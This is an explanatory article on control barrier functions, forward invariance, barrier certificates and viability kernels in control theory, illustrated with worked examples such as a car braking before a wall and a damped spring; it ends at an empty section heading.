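# Control barrier functions and invariant safe sets as formal specifications of safe operating limits

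## States, dynamics and operating envelopes

A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for proving that a machine will stay within stated limits, and for correcting commands that would take it outside them. It comes from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how inputs affect systems that change over time. The limit might be that a car must not hit the vehicle in front, or that an aircraft must not fly too slowly for its wings to produce enough lift. The engineer describes the machine's condition as a list of numbers, marks out a set of such lists, and tries to prove that a machine that starts inside the set can always remain there. A set with this property that lies wholly inside the limits is an invariant safe set.

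*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) mentions uses in cars, quadrotors, teams of robots and walking robots. Since about 2024, researchers have tried the same idea on language models and AI agents, where it is much less clear which numbers should make up the state.

### State, input and dynamics

The state of a system is the list of quantities that, together with the future inputs, determines how the modelled system evolves. It usually has to include quantities that do not appear in the safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude, which must never come within 30 metres of each other. This limit depends only on their positions, but the state has eight entries, two position coordinates and two velocity components for each aircraft. The velocities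 are needed because two aircraft flying in parallel can have the same positions as two about to collide.

Write x for the state and u for the input, meaning whatever the controller can choose at each moment: thrust, steering angle, brake pressure. The dynamics are the rule that gives the rate of change of x. Most work on control barrier functions assumes dynamics of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

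Here f(x) is the drift, or how the state would move if u were zero, and g(x) gives the direction and strength with which each input pushes the state. Both may depend on x in complicated ways, but u enters only multiplied by g(x), so there are no squares or sines of u. Control theorists call such a system control-affine. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that this form covers a broad class of robot models and makes the safety conditions linear in the input, so they take little computation to solve while the robot is moving. For digital controllers, which act at intervals, engineers often use a step-by-step version in which a function F(x, u) gives the next state directly.

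If f and g are reasonably smooth, the equation determines a single path through the state space, called a trajectory, for each choice of starting state and input over time. A feedback controller is a rule k that sets the input based on the current state, u = k(x). Substituting this rule into the equation gives the closed-loop system, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)k(x), in which the starting state alone determines the trajectory.

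Real actuators have limits. In the missile model of *Quadratic Programming Approach to Flight Envelope Protection Using Control Barrier Functions* (Autenrieb, 2025), the fins deflect by at most 30 degrees either way and turn no faster than 90 degrees per second. An input within such limits is admissible, and so is a controller that produces only admissible inputs. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a designer can make any controller admissible by clamping its output to the permitted range. If that range runs from −1 to 1 and the controller outputs 4, the actuator receives 1. Clamping guarantees that the hardware can carry out the command, but not that the command is safe.

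### A car and a wall

The following small system is enough to illustrate most of the theory. A car drives straight towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, v its closing speed in metres per second, and u its acceleration towards the wall in metres per second squared. Full throttle gives u = +3 and full braking gives u = −5. The state is the pair (d, v), and the dynamics are

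dd/dt = −v, dv/dt = u, with −5 ≤ u ≤ 3.

In the general form, f(x) = (−v, 0) and g(x) = (0, 1). When v is negative, the car is backing away from the wall, and a car at rest with u = 0 stays where it is. The car must not pass through the wall, so the limit is d ≥ 0.

The input does not appear in the equation for d, so the driver can change the distance only by changing the speed, and the effect on distance is delayed. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and approaching it at 20 metres per second. If the driver does nothing (u = 0), the distance after t seconds is 50 − 20t and the car reaches the wall after 2.5 seconds. At full throttle, the distance is 50 − 20t − 1.5t² and the car reaches the wall after about 2.15 seconds.

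### Operating envelopes

An operating envelope is a region of state space in which designers permit a system to run. The term comes from aviation, where the flight envelope covers speed, altitude, angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and load factor (roughly, lift as a multiple of weight). Autenrieb describes the usual picture of the flight envelope, the V-n diagram, which plots the permitted load factor against airspeed. The diagram ends on the left at the lowest speed at which the aircraft can avoid a stall, and on the right at the highest speed its structure tolerates, for instance before flutter sets in. Between those speeds, the upper and lower load limits vary with airspeed, so the envelope generally cannot be reduced to a separate minimum and maximum for each variable.

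Engineers use "envelope" for two rather different regions. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Over-Actuated Aircraft* (2020) contrasts the conventional envelope, which covers slow variables such as altitude and airspeed in steady flight, with a "dynamic envelope" of states that the aircraft can both reach from ordinary flight and return from within a given time. Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, similarly distinguish the flight envelope, where the aircraft respects its structural, aerodynamic, propulsion and control limits, from the emergency landing envelope, the states from which a pilot who has lost propulsion can still land safely. For example, an aircraft that loses propulsion may be well within its structural limits but too low to reach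 any runway.

The constraint set contains all states that do not violate the stated limit at this moment, even those from which a later violation is already unavoidable. It is usually written using a function c(x) that is nonnegative exactly when the state x respects the limit. For the car, c(x) = d. If there are several limits, each has its own function, and all of them must be nonnegative.

People choose a system's safe operating limits, and a mathematical proof about those limits cannot show that they are in the right place. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted racing cars, treats states in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle as failures. It includes these failure states and the permitted inputs in the car's operational design domain, the published conditions under which the car has to operate safely. The paper compares this domain to a social contract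 between operator, public and policymakers.

Some limits do not simply separate permitted conditions from forbidden ones. Mballo and colleagues divide flight conditions into nominal, degraded and critical. A pilot may enter the degraded region during an emergency landing, but doing so adds a penalty that grows with the time spent there and the severity of the conditions, and the total penalty must stay within a budget. This scheme still fits the constraint-set picture if the running total is added to the state, because the budget then becomes an ordinary limit on that state.

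### Now, under this controller, or under any

Three questions about a limit are easy to confuse: whether the system is within the limit now, whether it will stay within it under its current controller, and whether any admissible controller could keep it there.

The car at 50 metres and 20 metres per second satisfies the limit now, as d shows. Whether it continues to do so depends on how it is driven. Under a cruise control that keeps the speed constant, it hits the wall after the 2.5 seconds calculated above. Whether any controller could prevent the crash depends on the car's braking distance, regardless of how a particular driver behaves. Sometimes the answer is obvious without calculation, as in Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. With the brakes assumed here, that car reaches the wall in about 14 milliseconds, having slowed by about 0.07 metres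 per second. Until then it is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, even though a crash is unavoidable.

A set is forward invariant under a fixed controller if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. It is controlled invariant if some admissible controller makes it forward invariant. In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) stress that forward invariance is a property of the closed-loop system with a particular controller, whereas controlled invariance requires that a suitable controller exists.

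One common older method of flight envelope protection clips the reference command, so that the flight control system never receives a command for, say, more than the permitted load factor. Autenrieb objects that this ignores how the aircraft responds to the command. The actual value can overshoot the limit even when the commanded value stays within it.

A constraint set is seldom controlled invariant as it stands. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) calls this unlikely when the inputs have bounds, and *SafeSpace* (2026) makes the same point about sets that come straight from the requirements of a problem. What one looks for is a smaller set inside the constraint set that is controlled invariant. That is a safe set. The largest one is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which some choice of inputs avoids violation forever. Hence

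safe set ⊆ viability kernel ⊆ constraint set,

and in robot navigation, Derajić observes, the kernel is typically strictly smaller than the constraint set. Cohen, Molnar and Ames (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control for Autonomous Systems*, warn against one tempting shortcut in particular. The distance to an obstacle is a perfectly good way to define the constraint set, but it does not define a safe set unless the input acts directly on the rate of change of position. In the car it does not.

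Papers define "safe" differently. Hobbs and colleagues call a set safe if a given control law makes it forward invariant, so safety is undefined without a controller. Cohen and colleagues, like Derajić, require only that a suitable controller exists. By this second definition, a car that full braking would stop in time is in a safe state even if its driver is asleep. The first definition is the one that matters to a passenger, because a safe set is of little practical use until something in the control loop applies the inputs that keep the state inside it.

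### Safety and liveness

The technical sense of "safety" comes from computer science. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Ames and colleagues repeat the now familiar summary that bad things do not happen and good things eventually do. For a program that should compute an answer and stop, never stopping with a wrong answer is a safety property, and stopping is a liveness property. A program that runs forever satisfies this safety property but is useless because it violates the liveness property.

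Lamport's worked example is close to the control problem. One process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b of them, and another takes them out. The number n in the buffer must satisfy 0 ≤ n ≤ b at all times. Checking every possible order of events is impractical, so he looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. The requirement 0 ≤ n ≤ b is not enough, because when n = b and the first process is about to add a message, the requirement holds but the next step may break it, as with the car two feet from the wall. He therefore needs a stronger condition that also depends on where each process is in its program and excludes that state. The states that satisfy this condition form what control theory calls an invariant set inside the constraint set.

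Invariance is thus a safety property: a trajectory that starts in an invariant set never reaches the states outside, where the bad things are. Ames and colleagues pair it with asymptotic stability, the property that a system settles towards an equilibrium point, as an example of liveness. The difference shows in what would count as a violation. If the car hits the wall, there is a definite moment at which d fell below zero, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the failure. If the car is supposed to come to rest eventually at some parking place, no finite stretch of driving proves that it never will. (Strictly, asymptotic stability also includes a promise that the system stays close to the equilibrium if it starts close enough. That part is a safety property, and only the convergence is liveness.)

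In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that any safety property can be expressed as an invariant by adding variables to the program, just as the running total was added to the state of the damaged aircraft. Invariance does not cover liveness. A car that stays parked 50 metres from the wall satisfies d ≥ 0 forever but never gets anywhere. Progress has to come from another part of the design, usually a controller built for the task, whose commands the safety mechanism corrects. Some work attempts to extend barrier methods to liveness. *Filtering for Liveness*, for example, uses them for recurrence, the requirement that a system keep returning to a given region.

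### Chronology

Ames and colleagues trace the subject to the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a set to be invariant. Bony and Brezis independently rediscovered them around the 1970s. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, extended the study of invariance to systems with inputs. In computer science, Lamport dates the rigorous definition of safety to 1984 and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's definition of liveness to 1985.

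Barrier certificates followed in the 2000s, with Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie among their originators. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer published a first control version in 2007, and Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada began the modern line of work on control barrier functions in 2014. Work applying them to language models began in about 2024. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes barrier-function filters as one of the main ways to check the commands of AI-driven robots.

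## Forward invariance and barrier certificates

Proving that a set is forward invariant requires accounting for all of the infinitely many trajectories that start in it. Nagumo's theorem reduces this to checking the velocity at each point on the set's boundary. Barrier certificates, introduced about sixty years later, use a similar check to prove that a system starting in one region never reaches another.

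### Nagumo's theorem

With the controller fixed, the closed-loop system is dx/dt = f(x). A set C is forward invariant if every solution that starts in C stays there for as long as the solution exists. The definition includes this last condition because some solutions diverge to infinity in finite time. For example, the solution of dx/dt = x² starting from x = 1 is x = 1/(1 − t), which diverges at t = 1. The set x ≥ 0 is still forward invariant, since solutions that start in it never become negative while they exist. Jimenez Cortes, Thitsa and Coogan note in *Discontinuous Barrier Functions for Piecewise Continuous Dynamics* that this divergence cannot occur if C is compact, meaning closed and bounded.

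Now let C be the set where h(x) ≥ 0, for some continuously differentiable function h. Along a trajectory, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x) · f(x),

where the gradient ∇h is the list of partial derivatives of h and points in the direction in which h rises fastest. Suppose that the gradient is nonzero wherever h = 0, and that each starting state has only one solution. Then Nagumo's theorem, in its modern form, is that

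C is forward invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point where h(x) = 0.

Applying the test does not require solving the differential equation. The condition is necessary because if dh/dt is negative at a boundary point, the trajectory from that point has h < 0 an instant later and is outside the set. Sufficiency is harder to prove because the test allows dh/dt = 0, where the trajectory moves along the boundary and the first derivative alone does not determine whether it then stays in the set.

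The geometric version of the theorem uses the tangent cone. At a point x of C, this is the set of directions z in which a small step from x stays in C or misses it by a distance that is negligible compared with the step, meaning that dist(x + τz, C)/τ gets arbitrarily close to zero as the step size τ shrinks. For example, from a point on the edge of a disc of radius 1, a step of length τ along the tangent line ends about τ²/2 outside the disc. The ratio goes to zero, so the tangent direction is in the cone. A step straight outwards ends τ outside, so the ratio is 1 and that direction is not in the cone. At interior points every direction is in the cone, so the condition needs checking only on the boundary. When C is the set h ≥ 0 and the gradient is nonzero, the cone at a boundary point is the half-space of directions z with ∇h · z ≥ 0, and requiring f(x) to lie in it gives the test above.

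*Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) gives Nagumo's own condition in English. For every point of the set and every ε > 0, the set must contain a second point, less than ε later in time, such that the average velocity between the two differs from f by less than ε. This condition uses neither h nor cones, and it also covers sets with corners, where no single gradient describes the boundary.

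The car from the previous section gives an example of a set that fails the test. Its limit is d ≥ 0, so we set h = d. Then dh/dt = −v, which is negative at the wall if the car is still moving forwards. Since this rate does not depend on u, no controller can make the set pass.

A set whose boundary depends on speed can be forward invariant. Suppose the controller brakes in proportion to speed, u = −v, and consider the states where 0 ≤ v ≤ 5 and d ≥ v, with d the distance to the wall in metres and v the speed in metres per second. Let h = d − v. On the boundary where d = v, dh/dt = −v − u = −v + v = 0. The speed decreases towards zero, so it stays between 0 and 5, and the braking never exceeds the available 5 metres per second squared. The set is therefore forward invariant under this controller. Solving the equations confirms this. A car that starts 5 metres away at 5 metres per second is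 5e^(−t) metres from the wall after t seconds, so it approaches the wall but never reaches it.

### Why the theorem needs its hypotheses

Without the condition on the gradient, the test can give the wrong answer. Let h = −x² and dx/dt = 1. The set h ≥ 0 contains only the point x = 0, where dh/dt = −2x = 0, so the test passes. But the state leaves the set immediately, since it moves to the right at constant speed. The test fails to detect this because the gradient of h, −2x, is zero at x = 0, which makes dh/dt zero there whatever the velocity. The tangent cone gives the right answer because at a single point it contains only the zero vector, and f = 1 is not zero.

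Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, give an example where the problem is the choice of h, not the set. Let h = x³ and dx/dt = −1. The set is x ≥ 0, and dh/dt = −3x² is zero at x = 0, so the test again passes even though the state leaves the set. With h = x, the set is the same but dh/dt = −1, so the test correctly fails.

The test also needs solutions to be unique, because otherwise it can pass even though some solutions leave C. Let h = −x and dx/dt = 2√|x|, so that C is the set x ≤ 0. The gradient is −1 everywhere and the velocity is zero at x = 0, so the test passes. One solution starting from 0 stays there forever. But x = t² is also a solution, since its derivative 2t equals 2√(t²), and it leaves C immediately. Solutions that start inside C can leave too. From x = −1, the state reaches 0 after one second and can then either stay there or leave at any later time.

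Konda and colleagues would call this set weakly invariant, because at least one solution from each starting point stays inside. The velocity condition in Nagumo's 1942 paper guarantees only this weak form. To show that every solution stays inside, Nagumo also requires that the velocity at a point outside the set differ from the velocity at the nearest point inside by at most a constant K times the distance between them. No constant K works in the example, because the velocity is 2√x at x > 0 and 0 at the nearest point of C, so K would have to be at least 2/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

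Most papers make the stronger assumption that f is locally Lipschitz, which means that each state has a neighbourhood in which one such constant works for all pairs of points. Smooth equations of motion satisfy this, but a controller that switches abruptly between throttle and brake makes f discontinuous. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues extend the boundary test to piecewise continuous velocities, although they too assume that solutions are unique.

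A set can satisfy all the theorem's conditions and still have no safety margin. Where dh/dt = 0 on the boundary, even a slight outward push may take the state out of the set. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) uses a more restrictive cone and proves that the velocity lies in it if and only if the set satisfies a strict form of invariance that tolerates small added disturbances.

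### Barrier certificates

In many problems nobody hands the engineer a set to test. What is known is where the system may start and which states are unsafe, and the task is to find something that separates the two. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed searching for a function that does so. Let X₀ be the set of initial states and Xᵤ the set of unsafe states. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function B with

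- B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in X₀,
- B(x) > 0 for every x in Xᵤ,
- dB/dt = ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the region under study.

If such a function exists, no trajectory that remains in the region can go from X₀ to Xᵤ. B is at most zero on X₀ and positive on Xᵤ, so it would have to increase along such a trajectory. But the change in B is the integral of dB/dt, and dB/dt is never positive in the region, so B cannot increase.

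The signs are opposite to those for h because Prajna and Jadbabaie made B positive on the unsafe side. With B = −h, the forward invariant set is the set of states where B ≤ 0. The proof requires neither a nonzero gradient nor unique solutions, since the third condition applies throughout the region, not only on the boundary.

For an example, take a weight on a spring with friction. Let x₁ be its displacement and x₂ its velocity, in suitable units, so that

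dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂.

The term −x₁ is the pull of the spring and −x₂ is the friction. Suppose that the system starts somewhere within distance 1 of the origin, so that x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, and that the spring breaks if x₁ reaches 3. Try B = x₁² + x₂² − 4. At every starting state B is at most 1 − 4 = −3. At every unsafe state it is at least 9 − 4 = 5. Its rate of change is

dB/dt = 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂²,

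which is never positive. The spring therefore never breaks, whichever of the permitted states the weight starts from and however long it moves. The number 4 has nothing special about it, and any constant from 1 up to, but not including, 9 would do.

A poorly chosen function can fail on the same safe system, so one candidate's failure does not prove that a system is unsafe. The function B = x₁ − 2 separates the starting states from the unsafe ones just as well, but its rate of change is x₂, which is positive whenever the weight is moving to the right. Like distance alone in the car example, this function fails because it does not include velocity.

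Requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere is often stronger than necessary for safety, because it makes the set B ≤ c forward invariant for every constant c. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore proposed a second version that requires dB/dt ≤ 0 only where B = 0. This version is wrong as stated, as an example from Konda and colleagues shows. Let dx/dt = −1 and B = −x³, with starting states between 1 and 2 and unsafe states at −1 and below. B is negative on the first set and positive on the second, and dB/dt = 3x² is zero at x = 0, the only point where B = 0. All the conditions hold, yet the state moves from 1 to −1 in two seconds. Requiring dB/dt < 0 where B = 0 fixes the problem, and Ratschan's *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) and *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, by Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues, both give the condition in this strict form.

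Sogokon and colleagues also describe a relaxed condition that must still hold everywhere, dB/dt ≤ λB for some fixed number λ. They justify it by comparing B with the solution of db/dt = λb that starts from the same value. That solution is b(0)e^(λt), which never becomes positive if b(0) ≤ 0, and B can never rise above it. For example, the set x ≥ 0 is invariant under dx/dt = x because the state moves away from zero. With B = −x, the rate dB/dt = −x is positive for negative x, so the original condition fails there. The relaxed condition holds with λ = 1 because dB/dt = B.

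### How to find a certificate

The conditions on B are inequalities that must hold at infinitely many states, and a computer cannot check them one state at a time. For polynomials there is a way round this. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative, so writing it in that form proves the inequality for all states at once. In the spring example, three identities are enough:

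−B − (1 − x₁² − x₂²) = 3,

B − 5 − 6(x₁ − 3) = (x₁ − 3)² + x₂²,

−dB/dt = 2x₂².

Each right-hand side is a sum of squares (3 is the square of √3). At a starting state, the bracket in the first line is nonnegative, so −B is at least 3. At an unsafe state, x₁ − 3 is nonnegative, so B is at least 5 by the second line. The third line gives dB/dt ≤ 0. The multipliers 1 and 6 apply to the expressions that describe the starting and unsafe sets, and in general they can be sums of squares.

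To find a certificate this way, Prajna and Jadbabaie fix the maximum degree of B, then search for coefficients of B and multipliers that make the required expressions sums of squares. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it can be written as ZᵀQZ, where Z is a list of monomials such as 1, x₁ and x₁x₂, and Q is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Searching for such matrices is semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation for which good solvers exist.

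The solver requires the unknowns to enter linearly. They do if dB/dt ≤ 0 must hold everywhere, and in that case the average of any two valid certificates is also valid. If the condition applies only where B = 0, the formula contains a product of two unknowns, B and a multiplier, and the problem is no longer convex. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore fix one, solve for the other, and then swap.

They tried this on a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete jumps. It had three state variables and a controller that switches on and off. They wanted to prove that the first variable never exceeds 5 in magnitude under disturbances of magnitude up to 1. The convex search alone could prove this only for disturbances up to 0.005. Fixing that certificate and solving for the multipliers raised the limit to 0.625, and solving for a new certificate raised it to 1. The system was the same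 throughout, so the small first figure came from the restrictive condition, not from a lack of safety. The two authors acknowledge that alternating searches can also stop at a suboptimal solution.

The sum-of-squares method can miss valid certificates, because not every nonnegative polynomial is a sum of squares and a valid certificate may have a higher degree than the one the engineer chose. *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains* (2023) shows that a suitable formulation captures every polynomial certificate on bounded domains, but gives an example on an unbounded domain where the search misses the simple certificate B = −x. The starting set in that example is described by x³ ≥ 0, so the method needs x − σx³ to be a sum of squares for some sum of squares σ. No σ works, because the expression is negative just to the left of zero. (Describing the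 same set by x ≥ 0 removes this particular obstacle.) Numerical solvers also return rounded decimals, which may satisfy the conditions only approximately. The method in *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* refines the numerical answer and converts it to fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly.

Another approach is to guess a certificate and then look for a state at which it fails. Take the spring again, and suppose that B has the form x₁² + bx₂² − 4 with b unknown. Its rate of change is

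dB/dt = 2(1 − b)x₁x₂ − 2bx₂².

The search starts with the guess b = 2. A solver looking for states with dB/dt > 0 might return x₁ = −4, x₂ = 1, where the rate is 4. The rate at that state must be nonpositive, which requires b ≤ 4/3. The next guess is b = 1/2. The solver might return x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, where the rate is 1, and ruling out that state requires b ≥ 2/3. The midpoint of the remaining range is b = 1. No counterexample exists for this value, and the search ends once the solver proves that.

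Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Each failure shrinks the set of remaining candidates, and the final candidate is valid only because the solver has checked it over the whole region, not just at the collected states. *PRoTECT* (2024), a paper on a sum-of-squares tool of that name, describes another tool, FOSSIL, that uses the loop for continuous-time and discrete-time systems. Unlike sum-of-squares methods, the loop does not require B to be a polynomial, and some researchers use neural networks as candidates.

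Both approaches rely on certificates usually being easier to check than to find. Checking a certificate means deciding whether given inequalities hold for all states, while finding one also means deciding whether any coefficients make them hold. Sogokon and colleagues cite a result of Liu, Zhan and Zhao that an algorithm can always decide whether a given set is invariant if the set is described by polynomial inequalities and the dynamics are polynomial. They add that searching for such a set with the same kind of exact algebra takes too long to be practical. *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (2019) turns the check into a formal proof rule that a computer can apply and that also yields a disproof when the set is not invariant.

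Prajna and Jadbabaie remark that even confirming a given certificate is hard in general, because deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-hard problems. A sum-of-squares certificate avoids this difficulty by supplying the squares along with B. Anyone can then expand the brackets and compare coefficients, as with the three identities above, without having to trust the program that found the squares.

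### Converse theorems

When a search finds no certificate, either none exists or the search missed it. Converse theorems help distinguish these cases by stating when a safe system must have a certificate. Every safe system has one in a weak sense, because the set of all states reachable from X₀ is forward invariant and contains no unsafe state. Ratschan notes that this is of limited use, because even checking such a set involves computing reachable states. The desired certificate is a differentiable function B.

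Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, explain the idea with a four-state system. It starts in state 1, state 4 is unsafe, and the possible moves are from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 2 to 4. A certificate assigns a number to each state so that no move increases the number and state 4 has a higher number than state 1. No certificate exists for this system, because the moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 4 mean that the number at 4 can be no higher than the number at 1. If the last move ran from 4 to 2 instead, a certificate would exist, because no move would lead into state 4 and its number could be set above the number at 1. In general, linear programming duality implies that either a certificate exists or there is a path from the start to the unsafe state.

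For continuous systems, Prajna and Rantzer prove the corresponding result under the extra assumption that some function strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere in the region. An equilibrium in the region rules this out, because nothing changes at an equilibrium. The spring has an equilibrium at the origin, so their theorem does not apply to it as it stands, even though finding a certificate for it was easy.

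Ratschan replaces this assumption with robustness. He calls a system robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, it would remain safe even if its velocity were off by up to ε at every moment. If the system is robustly safe, the safe region is bounded, and the closures of the initial and unsafe sets (the sets together with their boundaries) do not meet, then a barrier certificate exists. His proof constructs one from the set of all states that the system could reach with such velocity errors. Error-free trajectories cross the boundary of this set only once, on their way in. For each state near the boundary, Ratschan records the time since its trajectory crossed the boundary, which is negative if the crossing is still to come. This number rises by one per second along every trajectory, and B is a smoothed version of it with the sign reversed.

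The robustness assumption cannot simply be dropped. Remove the friction from the spring, leaving dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁. Every trajectory now goes round the origin in a circle and returns to its starting point after 2π seconds, so a system that starts within radius 1 stays there and is safe. But it has no certificate of the strict kind. Somewhere between the starting states and the unsafe ones, B would have to be zero. From such a point the strict condition would make B negative at once and prevent it from climbing back to zero, whereas the circle brings the state back to the same point. Tiny errors in the velocity could also make the circles spiral outwards until the spring broke, so the system is safe without being robustly safe. (The original condition, dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere, does hold here with B = x₁² + x₂² − 4, which stays constant.)

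This restriction is mild in engineering, since few people would want to rely on a machine that the smallest error makes unsafe. The larger difficulty is finding the certificate that the theorem guarantees. Ratschan's construction begins with a reachable set, which certificates are meant to avoid computing, and his theorem does not bound the degree of polynomial needed. Letting B vary with time gives another necessary and sufficient condition, but according to *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024), such functions may be difficult to construct and use in practice. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) connects existence more closely to computation for systems with random disturbances over a limited time. It shows that a sum-of-squares search succeeds at some finite degree if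 the chance of leaving the safe set is strictly below the permitted level for every starting state. Nobody knows that degree in advance, so an unsuccessful search still does not show that the system is unsafe.

### Lyapunov functions, simulation and testing

Barrier certificates resemble Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at an equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and does not increase along trajectories. If V strictly decreases along trajectories except at the equilibrium, the state converges to the equilibrium. The function x₁² + x₂² in the spring example is a Lyapunov function, and subtracting 4 turned it into a barrier certificate. More generally, if V is smaller at every starting state than at any unsafe state, subtracting a suitable constant from V gives a certificate.

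A system can have a barrier certificate without having a Lyapunov function. The certificate only has to separate two sets, so it needs neither an equilibrium nor the bowl shape of a Lyapunov function. In the example dx/dt = x, a state that starts above zero grows without bound. B = −x proves that the state never becomes negative, but the state does not converge, so no Lyapunov function could show that it does. *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) uses converse Lyapunov theory to derive a converse barrier theorem for robustly safe systems. The difficulty is showing that a suitable Lyapunov function exists for the engineer's chosen safe set.

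A simulation follows one trajectory from one starting state for a limited time. The disc of starting states in the spring example contains infinitely many points, and no number of simulations covers them all, while the single calculation dB/dt = −2x₂² does. Engineers can also compute the reachable set for a whole region of starting states at once, but usually only up to some final time. Prajna and Jadbabaie give an example where any final time is too early. They add a cubic term to the spring,

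dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + (p/3)x₁³ − x₂,

where the constant p is uncertain and lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The system starts within 0.5 of the point (1.5, 0), and the unsafe set is the disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). When p = 1 there is an unstable equilibrium at x₁ = √3 ≈ 1.73, inside the starting region. A trajectory that begins very close to it can linger there for as long as one likes before moving away, so a calculation that stops at a fixed time misses part of what the system will do. A certificate of degree four proves safety for all time and for every p in the range.

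Simulation has an advantage when the system is unsafe. A single simulated trajectory that reaches the unsafe set is enough to show this, barring numerical error, whereas a failed search for a certificate leaves open whether the system is safe. It therefore makes sense to simulate first and attempt a proof once simulations stop producing failures.

Testing differs from both because it uses the machine itself. A certificate for the spring is a theorem about two equations, and it remains true whether or not they describe any real spring. If a certified spring breaks in a test, the error lies in the equations, the measured starting state, or the assumed breaking point.

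## Viability kernels and the states from which recovery is possible

Nagumo's test applies to a system with a fixed controller. Before anyone has chosen the controller, only one thing in the test changes. Let C be the set h(x) ≥ 0, with a nonzero gradient on its boundary. Then C is controlled invariant if and only if, at every boundary point, at least one admissible input u gives

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0.

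Different boundary points may need different inputs. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives this test and a tangent-cone version for closed sets with corners.

### The viability kernel

The first section described the viability kernel both as the largest safe set and as the set of states from which some choice of inputs avoids violation forever. Aubin (1999), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, proves that the two descriptions agree. They agree because if a trajectory never leaves the constraint set, then the rest of it, starting from any state along it, never leaves either, so the whole trajectory lies in the kernel. From any state in the constraint set but outside the kernel, every trajectory leaves the constraint set in finite time.

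Aubin proves this in his lecture notes for differential equations that may have several solutions from one starting point. The sets he calls viable are the weakly invariant sets of the previous section. A choice of inputs also gives many possible trajectories from one state, and he notes that the methods carry over to this case.

Every safe set lies inside the kernel, so any safe set we find approximates it from the inside, as *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out.

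### The car needs 40 metres

The kernel of the car and the wall follows from its stopping distance. Full braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second, so a car approaching at speed v stops after v/5 seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/10 metres. No admissible input slows it faster. The kernel therefore consists of the states with

d ≥ v²/10 when v > 0, and d ≥ 0 when v ≤ 0.

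The boundary test confirms that the car can stay in this set. With h = d − v²/10,

dh/dt = −v − (v/5)u = −v(1 + u/5).

On the boundary, full braking (u = −5) makes this rate zero, and anything weaker makes it negative. Inside the kernel and away from its boundary, any input is acceptable for the moment. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) describes the same pattern in a model of a lake and a neighbouring farm, where the choice of control matters only on the kernel's boundary. Outside the kernel, even the most severe control cannot keep the lake and farm within their limits.

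At 20 metres per second, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is only 30 metres from the wall at that speed, it is still within the constraint set, but even under full braking it will hit the wall after two seconds at 10 metres per second. A monitor that checks only whether the distance to the wall, d, is positive raises no alarm until the crash, whereas one that checks the viability kernel raises it while braking can still prevent the crash. The kernel, rather than the constraint set, is therefore the right formal counterpart of a safe operating envelope.

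The kernel depends on the available inputs as well as on the limit. If the brakes were half as strong, the car would need 80 metres to stop, although the limit would be the same. The gentle controller u = −v keeps invariant the set d ≥ v with speeds from 0 to 5. This set lies well inside the kernel. At 5 metres per second, it requires 5 metres of room, while the kernel requires only 2.5.

A kernel can also be empty. Suppose a glider in still air always sinks by at least 1 metre per second and must stay at an altitude between 0 and 1,000 metres. Whatever the pilot does, it reaches the ground within 1,000 seconds, so the kernel is empty. Aubin proves more generally that if the constraint set is closed and bounded and its kernel is empty, there is a single finite time by which every trajectory has left the set.

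### Finding the kernel by deletion

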